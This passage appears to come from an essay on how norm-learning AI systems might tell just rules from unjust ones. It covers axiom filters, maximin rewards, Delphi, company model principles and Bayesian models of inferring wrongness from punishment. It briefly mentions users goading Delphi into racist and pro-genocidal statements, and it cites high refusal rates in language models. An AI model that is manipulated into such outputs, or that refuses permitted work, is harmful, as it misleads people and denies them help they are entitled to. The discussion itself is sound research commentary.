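- If an act is obligatory, every more general version of it is obligatory.

Kicking a dog is a specific way of harming someone, so the ban on harm covers it. Helping an injured person is a specific way of helping, but a duty to help doesn't require helping in every specific way, since nobody could do all of them. From "you must help others" the learner can derive only a more general duty, such as "you must interact with others". The learner adopted the ban on helping the injured even though it had an axiom in favour of helping. The axioms provide even less basis for rejecting a ban on sitting in front, because none of them favours sitting.

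The axioms work better if the town states its practice as a duty of the driver. "Drivers should order Black passengers out of the front seats" requires an unfair act, which an axiom forbids. The learner would still need a fact connecting the norm to the axiom, such as the rule in Olson's thesis that banishing people because they are disabled is discriminatory. Somebody would have to write a similar rule for race, and the record would have to give race as the driver's reason. If the driver wrote down "rude to other passengers", the learner would miss the discrimination.

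Even with that fact, the learner would oddly hold both that drivers must not move Black passengers to the back and that Black passengers must not sit in front. A robot driver with these views would leave a Black woman in her front seat, but a travel assistant with the same views would tell her she ought to sit further back.

The enforcer's act is also hard to judge, because axioms against harm and against hindering freedom seem to forbid nearly every sanction, including throwing a shoplifter out of a shop. Olson and Forbus discuss the similar case of a surgeon who has to cut a patient to cure him. They consider such contradictions useful because they reveal moral dilemmas, which a system might resolve by comparing the harms. In his thesis, Olson suggests that axioms might produce reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgement to a person. That is sensible if dilemmas are occasional,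 but almost everything a security guard does would count as one.

Adding an axiom that permits any harmless act would protect the woman on the bus, but it would also abolish most conventions. Of the 75 conventions in the Inverted World, 22 were bans. The learner adopted all of them, and this counts as a success in the test because a newcomer should respect harmless local customs. With the extra axiom, the learner would have to reject every custom that forbids something harmless.

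A more promising repair is to examine what happens to people who comply. Olson and Forbus plan to have their learner reason about the consequences of failing to act, so that it could infer, for example, that refusing to share hinders another person. In the bus case, the learner might then recognize that a passenger who obeys the ban has to stand beside empty seats. The filter could also require a reason whenever a rule binds only one group. But plenty of good rules do that, such as a ban on selling alcohol to children, so the learner would still have to judge the reason.

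### Rewarding help for the worst off

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) presents another design, RAWL·E, named after the political philosopher John Rawls. It gives agents a principle about consequences called *maximin*, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off individual does. If one policy leaves two people with 10 and 2 units of well-being, and another leaves them with 6 and 4, maximin ranks the second higher although its total is smaller.

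After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It then rewards or penalises itself:

- +0.4 if the lowest well-being rose
- 0 if it stayed the same
- −0.4 if it fell

Woodgate and colleagues call this a *self-directed sanction* and compare it to happiness at having helped or guilt at having done wrong. In their description of the experiments, the penalty applies when an agent could have raised the minimum and didn't. The agent adds the sanction to its ordinary reward and learns from the sum.

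They tested the design in two simulations with four agents and twelve berries. In the "capabilities harvest", short agents can reach only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the "allotment harvest", each agent may pick only in its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In both, agents lose health over time, regain some by eating, and can throw berries to one another. Each of the 2,000 test runs lasted up to 50 steps. The table compares RAWL·E agents with ordinary learning agents. *Well-being* is roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 for perfect equality.

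| Average result | Capabilities, ordinary | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotments, ordinary | Allotments, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E agents shared more, and the worst-off agent gained most. The worst-off agents didn't eat significantly more berries, though, so much of their gain seems to be berries they were still carrying. The reward design may also have increased sharing. To keep total rewards similar, the researchers gave RAWL·E agents 0.8 for eating or finding a berry and ordinary agents 1.0, but gave both 0.5 for throwing one. Throwing was therefore relatively more rewarding for RAWL·E agents even without the self-directed sanction.

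Woodgate and colleagues present their work as an answer to the is-ought gap, but their agents start without norms instead of filtering existing ones. A behaviour counts as a norm once 90 per cent of the group has adopted it. Maximin influences which norms emerge, and agents never examine an established norm and reject it.

An established norm could easily outweigh the self-directed sanction. If a RAWL·E agent joined a village that fined anyone two points for throwing berries to short agents, a throw that helped the worst-off agent would earn 0.5 plus 0.4 before the fine. The fine would turn that into a loss of 1.1, so the agent would probably learn to keep its berries.

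A designer could use maximin as a filter by applying it to rules instead of single actions. Say the bus has 40 seats, 20 of which the company reserves for white passengers, and one morning it carries 10 white and 30 Black passengers. The rule leaves 10 Black passengers standing next to 10 empty seats. Everyone could sit if the rule were dropped, which would make the worst-off passengers better off, so maximin rules it out. Olson and Forbus's axioms couldn't do that.

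On a morning with 20 white and 20 Black passengers, everyone has a seat with or without the segregated seating rule. A filter that measured well-being in seats would not flag the rule. To flag it, the filter would have to count humiliation as a loss, and a designer who didn't regard segregation as humiliating wouldn't think to include that.

### Principles around language models

Designers of language models have also tried to combine higher principles with learning from people. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi to predict moral judgements about everyday situations. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated white Americans whom they or earlier projects had recruited online. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

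Jiang and colleagues started from examples instead of principles for two reasons. First, general principles conflict in ordinary cases. Someone who lies to spare a loved one's feelings, for example, breaks a norm against lying but keeps one against hurting people. Second, the researchers wanted to limit the influence of their own values, since whoever chooses the principles has a lot of discretion.

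The examples brought in other people's values. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors to Delphi's public website soon got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and how its makers added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues accept that a system built only on crowdsourced judgements will absorb the crowd's shared prejudices.

Jiang and colleagues propose adding top-down constraints, again following Rawls. In 1951 he suggested finding moral principles by studying the judgements of many people. He later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can also correct common judgements. For instance, a model that has learned to excuse violence for a child's sake might excuse exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child, and a constraint could rule that out. Jiang and colleagues report two studies of systems that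 combine both approaches, but say that Delphi itself includes only the part that learns from judgements.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8 per cent of new examples. This figure measures only agreement, so a Delphi trained and tested in the Inverted World could score just as well. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most focus on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen cases. They doubt that this adequately tests moral reasoning.

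Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one against helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Otherwise it relies mainly on judgement. Claude is supposed to weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority against other values, including equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Anthropic says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may decline as a conscientious objector would, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist human oversight.

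The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source, with the company's own rules above those of developers and users. The assistant must not break the law itself, and it must not help with persecution or mass surveillance, whoever asks. It also must not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality, for example by reporting people on its own initiative. An assistant following this last rule would not have denounced the German soldier who criticised Hitler to his wife.

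Both documents give a model grounds to refuse a driver who wants help keeping Black passengers out of the front seats. They are less clear about a passenger who wants to break a local rule, because respect for law then conflicts with respect for equality. Written principles also don't guarantee that a model will act on them, as the high refusal rates in *Blind Refusal* suggest.

### Whose principles

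A filter gives power to whoever writes it, an objection Olson raises against himself. He had criticised learners that believe something merely because other people said it, but a learner with axioms believes its axioms merely because its designers said so. He compares the designers to a god whose commands define right and wrong, and grants that he may have given the designers a higher status than everyone else who supplies evidence.

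He replies that the axioms should be few and very abstract, which makes them less dependent on any one society. In his thesis he adds that designers should choose them behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, as if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. He then writes of the objector, "I am not sure I have disarmed them."

His doubt is justified, because whoever supplies the facts largely decides what an abstract axiom permits. In 1896 the US Supreme Court considered a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. The majority accepted that the Constitution guaranteed equal protection but upheld the law anyway, saying that if Black people felt branded as inferior, that was only their own interpretation. A learner with an axiom against unfairness and the majority's view of the facts would have approved of segregation. Justice Harlan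 dissented, reaching the opposite conclusion from the same constitutional text.

The choice of axioms also matters. Olson mentions Kohlberg's principles of justice, fairness and natural rights as possible starting points, but also Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A designer in 1954 England who took sanctity as an axiom, and thought sex between men impure, would have built a learner that "knew" it was wrong. Because knowledge overrides belief, no later pardon or change in public opinion could have corrected the learner. One that followed the community would at least have changed when the community did.

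Lists of human rights are a natural alternative to axioms that one researcher picks. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, grants its rights without distinction by race or sex. It grants freedoms as well as imposing limits, so unlike Olson's axioms, it gives a reason to call a harmless act permitted. Anthropic drew on it for an early set of principles in 2023, and Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's makers tested their system against it.

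Such a list has broader backing than a company's own document, but it also depends on who wrote it. In 1948 much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote at the United Nations. South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, abstained. The wording also needs interpretation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but in 1955 the commission that screened complaints under it rejected one from a man West Germany had punished for gay sex. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights held that a similar law in Northern Ireland violated the same article. A filter built on that article would have let such a ban through in 1955 and blocked it in 1981.

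Developers can also ask the public for principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting principles had about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. This process gives the principles a better mandate than a company's private opinion would, though users in other countries had no say.

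Public input works best against rules that people enforce but privately dislike. An anonymous vote among the married men in Riyadh would have revealed how many of them wanted women to be free to work, whereas a record of who disapproved of whom would have hidden it. A vote does little against an injustice that most people support. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. Many states banned such marriages at the time, and a filter based on public input would have kept the ban.

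A rights list can protect a minority that would lose the vote. Ten years before that poll, the Universal Declaration had affirmed the right to marry without limitation due to race. But a list protects only the people its drafters or interpreters had in mind, and those it leaves out need a way to object. A designer could let anyone bound by a rule challenge the filter's result, and have people outside the company decide the challenge. The woman on the bus could then give evidence about what the rule does to her, which was missing from both the arrest record and the axioms.

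## Treating punishment only as evidence

When police arrest a Black woman for sitting at the front of a bus, an observer who trusts the police may conclude that she did something wrong, while one who is sure that sitting down harms nobody may conclude that the police are enforcing a racist rule. A learner that treats sanctions only as evidence keeps both explanations open. This is *joint inference*, estimating two unknowns together from the same observation.

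### One sanction, two conclusions

Suppose guards are either just or biased. A just guard makes some mistakes, sanctioning 90 per cent of wrong acts and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A biased guard sanctions 70 per cent of each. A learner sees a guard sanction somebody for an unfamiliar act. Beforehand, the learner gave even odds that the act was wrong and thought the guard was 80 per cent likely to be just.

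| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a sanction | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act, just guard | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 67% |
| Harmless act, just guard | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 7% |
| Wrong act, biased guard | 10% | 70% | 0.07 | 13% |
| Harmless act, biased guard | 10% | 70% | 0.07 | 13% |

The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The two rows with a wrong act add up to 80 per cent, so a single sanction has raised the probability that the act is wrong from 50 to 80 per cent. If the guard had been only 20 per cent likely to be just, the same sanction would have raised it to 56 per cent.

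Now suppose the person was punished for sitting on an empty bench, which the learner thought only 5 per cent likely to be wrong. If the learner also thought the guard 80 per cent likely to be just, the punishment raises the probability that sitting there is wrong to 17 per cent and lowers the probability that the guard is just to 44 per cent. The learner has therefore found out more about the guard than about whether sitting there is wrong.

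The robot's earlier calculation about the benches estimated whether a rule was in force. This one estimates whether the act deserves a sanction. That is a moral question, so the learner must start with some moral beliefs.

The same method can detect favouritism if the record includes people who were let off. A biased guard is now one who sanctions members of group B 90 per cent of the time and members of group A 10 per cent of the time, whatever they do. The learner again starts with a 50 per cent probability that loitering is wrong and an 80 per cent probability that the guard is just. It sees the guard sanction a member of B for loitering, which raises the probability that loitering is wrong to 78 per cent. Then it sees the guard let off a member of A who did the same thing. The probability that loitering is wrong drops back to 50 per cent, and the probability that the guard is just falls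 to 31 per cent.

### How people interpret a punishment

Psychologists have found that people reason in roughly this way. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, modelled an observer who imagines how an enforcer chooses between doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly. In the observer's mind, the enforcer gives each response a score:

score = (weight on justice) × (how well the response fits the act) + (weight on the target) × (effect on the target)

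A punishment fits best when the harm it does to the target matches the wrongness of the act, and it fits less well as it becomes too lenient or too harsh. Punishment hurts, so its effect on the target is negative. An enforcer who cares about the target (a positive weight) therefore leans towards leniency, while one who wants to hurt them (a negative weight) leans towards harshness, whatever they did.

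The enforcer usually picks the response with the highest score, but not always. The model uses a standard choice rule called *softmax*:

chance of choosing a response ∝ exp(β × its score)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With a large β the enforcer nearly always picks the best response, and with a β of zero the choice is random.

This example uses two invented village elders and sets β to 1. Harm and wrongness are measured on the same scale, where mild punishment does 3 units of harm and harsh punishment does 6. The fit is minus the gap between the punishment's harm and the act's wrongness. The just elder gives justice a weight of 1 and the target a weight of 0, while the hostile elder gives justice a weight of 0 and the target a weight of −0.5.

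| Elder and act | Does nothing | Punishes mildly | Punishes harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just elder, moderately wrong act (3) | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| Just elder, very wrong act (6) | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95% |
| Hostile elder, any act | 4% | 17% | 79% |

The observer sees only the response and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(wrongness, weights | response) ∝ P(response | wrongness, weights) × P(wrongness, weights)

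A harsh punishment could be a just elder's response to a very wrong act or a hostile elder's response to any act. An observer who already trusts the elder will therefore learn mostly about the act, while one who knows the act is minor will learn mostly about the elder.

Radkani and Saxe tested the model on 100 American adults, who read about unfamiliar acts and punishments in five invented societies. Two of the stories described the authority as someone who either cared about justice or didn't. The other three described the act as harmless, somewhat wrong or very wrong. Participants gave their opinions on seven-point scales before learning how the authority responded, and again for each possible response.

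When the authority was legitimate, participants judged a punished act about 1.7 points more wrong than an unpunished one. When it was illegitimate, the difference was only about 0.8 points, and participants answered "I don't know" much more often. (Here "legitimate" meant only that the authority cared about justice. The experiment didn't vary how it had gained its power.)

An authority described as not caring about justice still had about half the influence of one described as caring about it. In a pilot study, people who knew nothing about an authority leaned towards thinking it was just, and participants in the main study may have partly kept that assumption despite the description. A model trained on ordinary people's moral judgements could learn the same tendency to assume that enforcers are just.

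Participants also judged the authority by what it punished. If they knew the act was very wrong, they rated an authority that punished it about 2.4 points higher on caring about justice than one that didn't. If they knew the act was harmless, they rated the punishing authority about 1.2 points lower. Their opinion of an authority changed most when it ignored a very harmful act. Under the Classifier Norm Model, a department store's silence about its cleaners' missing wages would count as approval of underpaying them, but these participants would probably have thought less of the store for it.

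### When more punishments don't settle the argument

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025), a paper in the journal *PNAS* with the same main title, added a third term to the score to represent what the enforcer personally gains or loses by punishing. The researchers ran three experiments with 1,254 American adults in total, using stories in which an authority might catch somebody "daxing" and take away half their "jats". The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data.

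The first experiment confirmed the earlier pattern, with a difference of about 1.3 points under a just authority and 0.7 under an unjust one. The second experiment varied the authority's relationship with the target. People learned more about an act when the authority punished an ally or spared a competitor, although the result was marginal in one of the two conditions. Both choices go against what the authority would otherwise want, so the act itself more likely explains them. In the third experiment, people thought authorities were more just when they acted against their own interests.

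The model, fitted only to the first experiment, predicted how people in the other two would change their minds about the act with a correlation of 0.87. The simpler rule that harsher punishment means a worse act had a correlation of 0.70.

A fourth, smaller experiment tested what happens when people with different opinions watch the same authority punish daxing harshly four times. In one imaginary society, half the people already thought daxing was wrong and the other half trusted the authority. The two halves ended up agreeing about both the act and the authority. In a second society, half thought daxing was wrong, half thought it was harmless, and nobody knew much about the authority. After four punishments, the two halves were still 2 points apart on the act and now also about 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice. The model had predicted both outcomes.

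Observers who see the same punishments can reach opposite conclusions about whether a guard is just. Suppose two observers each give a guard a 50 per cent chance of being just, but one thinks an act 95 per cent likely to be wrong and the other only 5 per cent. After the guard punishes the act four times in a row, the first observer thinks the guard 72 per cent likely to be just and the second only 12 per cent, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe says that people tend to assume anyone who disagrees with them must have different evidence or be crazy, when the disagreement can come from different starting beliefs. Two robots that learned from the same log could disagree for the same reason.

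These findings come only from English-speaking adults in the United States who read invented stories and reported their beliefs. They don't establish that a language model does the same thing unprompted.

### What machines can do so far

AI researchers have built parts of such a learner. Wynn and colleagues simulated group discussions of exam questions, and one of the norm-learning components they tested keeps a separate estimate of what each member believes the rule to be and how that member enforces it. This is the closest of their designs to joint inference, but it doesn't estimate whether an enforcer is fair, which the simulation didn't require. Attending to sanctions made their learners copy fewer irrelevant habits, but they still copied some. For future designs, Wynn and colleagues suggest a causal question about whether the group would still have sanctioned a message if it had left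 out one particular feature. A learner in the shopping centre could similarly estimate whether the guard would have sanctioned this loiterer if he had belonged to A.

A robot that learns only from its own penalties can't discover that the guards treat A and B differently. It also has to learn from what happens to others, which current models do badly. Li and colleagues found that the models in their simulated cafés and shops learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, and revised this belief only after it was penalised for a move of its own. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own experience.

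Language models can also fail to use evidence they have about an enforcer. In the simulations in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents trusted every partner equally, whatever the partner had punished before, unless prompted to consider the partner's past behaviour. Agents that had distinct personalities and were built to model their partners put more trust in those who had punished selfishness, as people do.

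The closest mathematical parallel is training language models on human feedback. Human annotators choose the better of two answers, and the system infers a *reward*, a score for how good each answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the reward. Some newer methods, including those in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), estimate the reward and the annotators' reliability together. The method in the 2025 paper alternates between improving its estimate of the reward and its estimate of how closely each annotator's choices follow that reward.

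A designer could adapt these methods to sanctions, with guards in place of annotators. But a guard's reliability doesn't show that his punishments are just. An unreliable annotator chooses almost at random, whereas a guard who is hostile to B may be very consistent. The title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on learning from several experts, suggests another possibility, that some feedback is best read in reverse. For example, the police who arrested people for hiding Jews from the Nazis were punishing something right. In the PNAS experiments, punishment never made people think better of an act. Radkani and colleagues explain that, to produce that effect, their model would need observers who suspect that an authority gains from repressing good deeds. A learner that will read the records of dictatorships also needs to consider that hypothesis.

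### Deference and filtering as special cases

With different starting beliefs, the same calculation produces something like deference or filtering. In the table, a guard punishes an act that seems harmless, once and then three times in a row. The learner starts out 5 per cent confident that the act is wrong and 80 per cent confident in the guard, except where it is certain.

| The learner is | Act is wrong, after one sanction | After three | Guard is just, after one sanction | After three |
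|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the guard is just | 32% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Certain that the act is harmless | 0% | 0% | 36% | 1% |
| Uncertain about both | 17% | 33% | 44% | 30% |

The first learner resembles one that defers, because a few sanctions can convince it of almost anything. The second has a built-in filter, and each sanction only lowers its opinion of the guard. Olson and Forbus's learner combines the two kinds of certainty, because it treats its axioms as certain and, where they don't apply, treats the community as always right.

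The comparison has limits because the legal scholars' case for deference rests on who has the authority to decide. A learner could accept that case and still think a particular law is mistaken.

Uncertainty about the guard doesn't protect the third learner for long either. After ten sanctions in a row, it assigns a 73 per cent probability to the act being wrong and 71 per cent to the guard being just. In the example, just guards punish wrong acts more consistently than biased guards punish anything, so a long unbroken run suggests a just guard. But real persecution can also be very consistent. The thousands of convictions for gross indecency in the English court files of 1954 would persuade this learner that sex between men was wrong and that the courts were just.

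Part of the error is to count every conviction as a separate moral judgement. The judges were applying one Act of Parliament, so a thousand convictions give little more evidence about its merit than one does. A learner should count the statute roughly once, and count separately only decisions in which the enforcer was free to choose otherwise. This prevents repeated convictions from inflating the evidence, but the learner may still start with too much faith in Parliament.

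### Evidence from people under the rule

To judge the enforcer, a learner needs evidence the enforcer didn't produce. There was plenty of it after Rosa Parks was arrested in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955. She had refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and a court fined her. Black residents then stayed off the buses for more than a year, and many of them walked miles to work. Four other women who had suffered under the seating rules sued and testified in federal court. That court found bus segregation unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1956.

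A log of sanctions would include the fine but leave out most of the rest. It would even make the protest look like further wrongdoing, because the authorities arrested dozens of the boycott's leaders.

People rarely join a boycott and walk to work for a year over a rule that does them no harm. Suppose those bound by a rule accept that much hardship to protest it in 30 per cent of cases when it is unjust and 3 per cent when it is fair. If the probability that a rule is fair starts at 80 per cent, a boycott lowers it to 29 per cent, while the absence of one raises it only to 85 per cent. Where protest is very dangerous, its absence is even weaker evidence that the rule is fair.

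But people also protest against justice. In 1957 a white crowd in Little Rock, Arkansas, tried to keep nine Black pupils out of a high school. A learner has to compare what each side stood to lose to tell this protest from the boycott. The boycotters wanted seats that anyone could use, and the crowd wanted to keep other people's children out of the school.

Appeals are most useful as evidence when the higher court can question the rule itself. If it can only check whether a lower court applied the statute correctly, a failed appeal is little evidence that the statute is just. Testimony from punished people can instead suggest injustice where there was none, since guilty people also say that they did nothing wrong. A learner can give it more weight when many people independently describe the same treatment, or when witnesses who have escaped punishment risk it by coming forward, as two of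 the gay men who spoke to the Wolfenden Committee did.

How strongly a sanction indicates wrongdoing also depends on who gains from it. In 2015 the US Justice Department reported that the city's need for revenue had shaped how police in Ferguson, Missouri, enforced the law. A learner that knew this should treat a Ferguson fine as weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a fine that brought the city no money.

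Enforcers can exploit this kind of reasoning. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) added to the enforcer's score a term for making the right impression on an audience. The model reproduced the results of several experiments. In one, people with 50 cents could spend most of it to punish a stranger who had shared money unfairly. They punished more often and spent more on it when a future partner would see their choice. In another, a small reward for punishing made people less willing to do it, presumably because they didn't want to look greedy.

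Saxe advises authorities to make a punishment look proportionate and caring, so that observers take it as a lesson and don't suspect bullying. That is good advice for parents, but a biased guard could follow it too. If the guards knew that the robot trusted sanctions they made a sacrifice to impose, they could stay late to eject members of B while the robot watched.

### Whether the priors do all the work

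A critic could object that joint inference only gives back the morality the designer put in. The learner's prior probability that bench-sitting is wrong was 5 per cent because the designer chose that number, and a designer who disliked people sitting around could have chosen 95.

The objection is partly right. Theft could be wrong in one town, where just guards punish it, and good in another, where perverse guards punish good deeds. Both towns would produce identical logs, so a learner couldn't work out which town it was in, however much data it had. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) similarly argues that the same behaviour fits someone who pursues a goal competently and someone who pursues the opposite goal in a perfectly self-defeating way. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right, so a learner trying to infer what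 people want needs assumptions that their behaviour can't supply.

But a learner can test an enforcer using only a few judgments that are hardly in dispute, without a firm opinion about every act. Suppose it is sure that assault is wrong and that holding a door open is harmless, and it gives a new guard only a 20 per cent chance of being just. It then sees the guard sanction four assaults and ignore four people holding doors. The probability that the guard is just rises to 98 per cent, so the learner has good reason to trust the guard's judgment when he sanctions something unfamiliar.

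This approach relies on far fewer moral assumptions than a complete list of right and wrong, but an enforcer can be fair in one area and unjust in another. The English courts that convicted Alan Turing also convicted burglars and acquitted innocent people. If a learner therefore trusted them at 98 per cent, and put the chance that sex between men is wrong at 5 per cent, a single conviction would raise that chance to 30 per cent. The learner should instead estimate its trust separately for different kinds of rules, and be slowest to trust an enforcer on rules that bind only people with no say in making them. The designer again needs a moral view to decide that this distinction matters.

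Treating punishment as evidence at least makes the choice of prior visible. A critic can dispute the 5 per cent prior and recalculate with another number. If the conclusion barely changes across all the priors that reasonable people would defend, it rests mainly on the evidence, but if it changes a great deal, the learner should report that it doesn't know.

### Comply, decline or ask

The robot can't decide whether to obey a norm from the probability that it is unjust alone. Even someone certain that a norm is unjust can have reason to comply, because other people rely on it or would face reprisals if someone defied it. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that citizens of a reasonably just society should generally obey unjust laws, provided the injustice stays within certain limits. He added that this duty becomes doubtful for minorities who have borne the injustice for many years.

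The robot has no need to sit down, so it can keep off the benches without deciding whether the bench rule is fair. It would need much more confidence that the rule is fair to make people keep off them too.

Suppose that moving on somebody who did nothing wrong does 10 units of harm, and leaving a wrongdoer alone does 4. If the robot has nobody to ask, it should act only when it is more than 71 per cent sure that the act is wrong, because 10 / (10 + 4) = 0.71. Now suppose it can ask somebody who will settle the question, and that asking costs 1 unit in delay and trouble. It should then do as follows:

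- leave the person alone if the act is less than 25 per cent likely to be wrong
- ask if the probability is between 25 and 90 per cent
- act if it is above 90 per cent

The robot should ask after the single sanctions in the first example, which left the learner at 80 or 56 per cent. At 17 per cent, it should leave the person on the bench alone. It can tell the company that it won't move people on, and the company can send a guard.

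How certain an assistant should be before reporting someone depends on the harm that reporting or staying silent could do. If a hotel's assistant had reported two men for asking for a double bed in 1954, they could have gone to prison, while saying nothing would have harmed nobody. The assistant would have needed near certainty before reporting them, and past convictions alone could never have justified that certainty.

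*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* proposes a cautious rule for a similar problem. The system generates several answers and picks the one whose lowest plausible reward is highest. A robot could choose actions the same way, but which action counts as cautious depends on what its designer fears. A designer who fears disorder would make the robot move everyone on, while one who fears harassing innocent people would make it leave everyone alone.

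Asking helps only if the answer could change the decision. The guard who ejected the bench-sitter will say the rule is good, and the robot could have predicted that. The robot is more likely to learn something new from the regular customers who use the benches and from somebody at the company who can change the rule.

The robot must also avoid exposing anyone by asking. If the hotel's assistant had asked the manager what to do about the two men at the desk, it would have reported them by asking. It would have had to ask about the rule before they arrived, without naming anyone.
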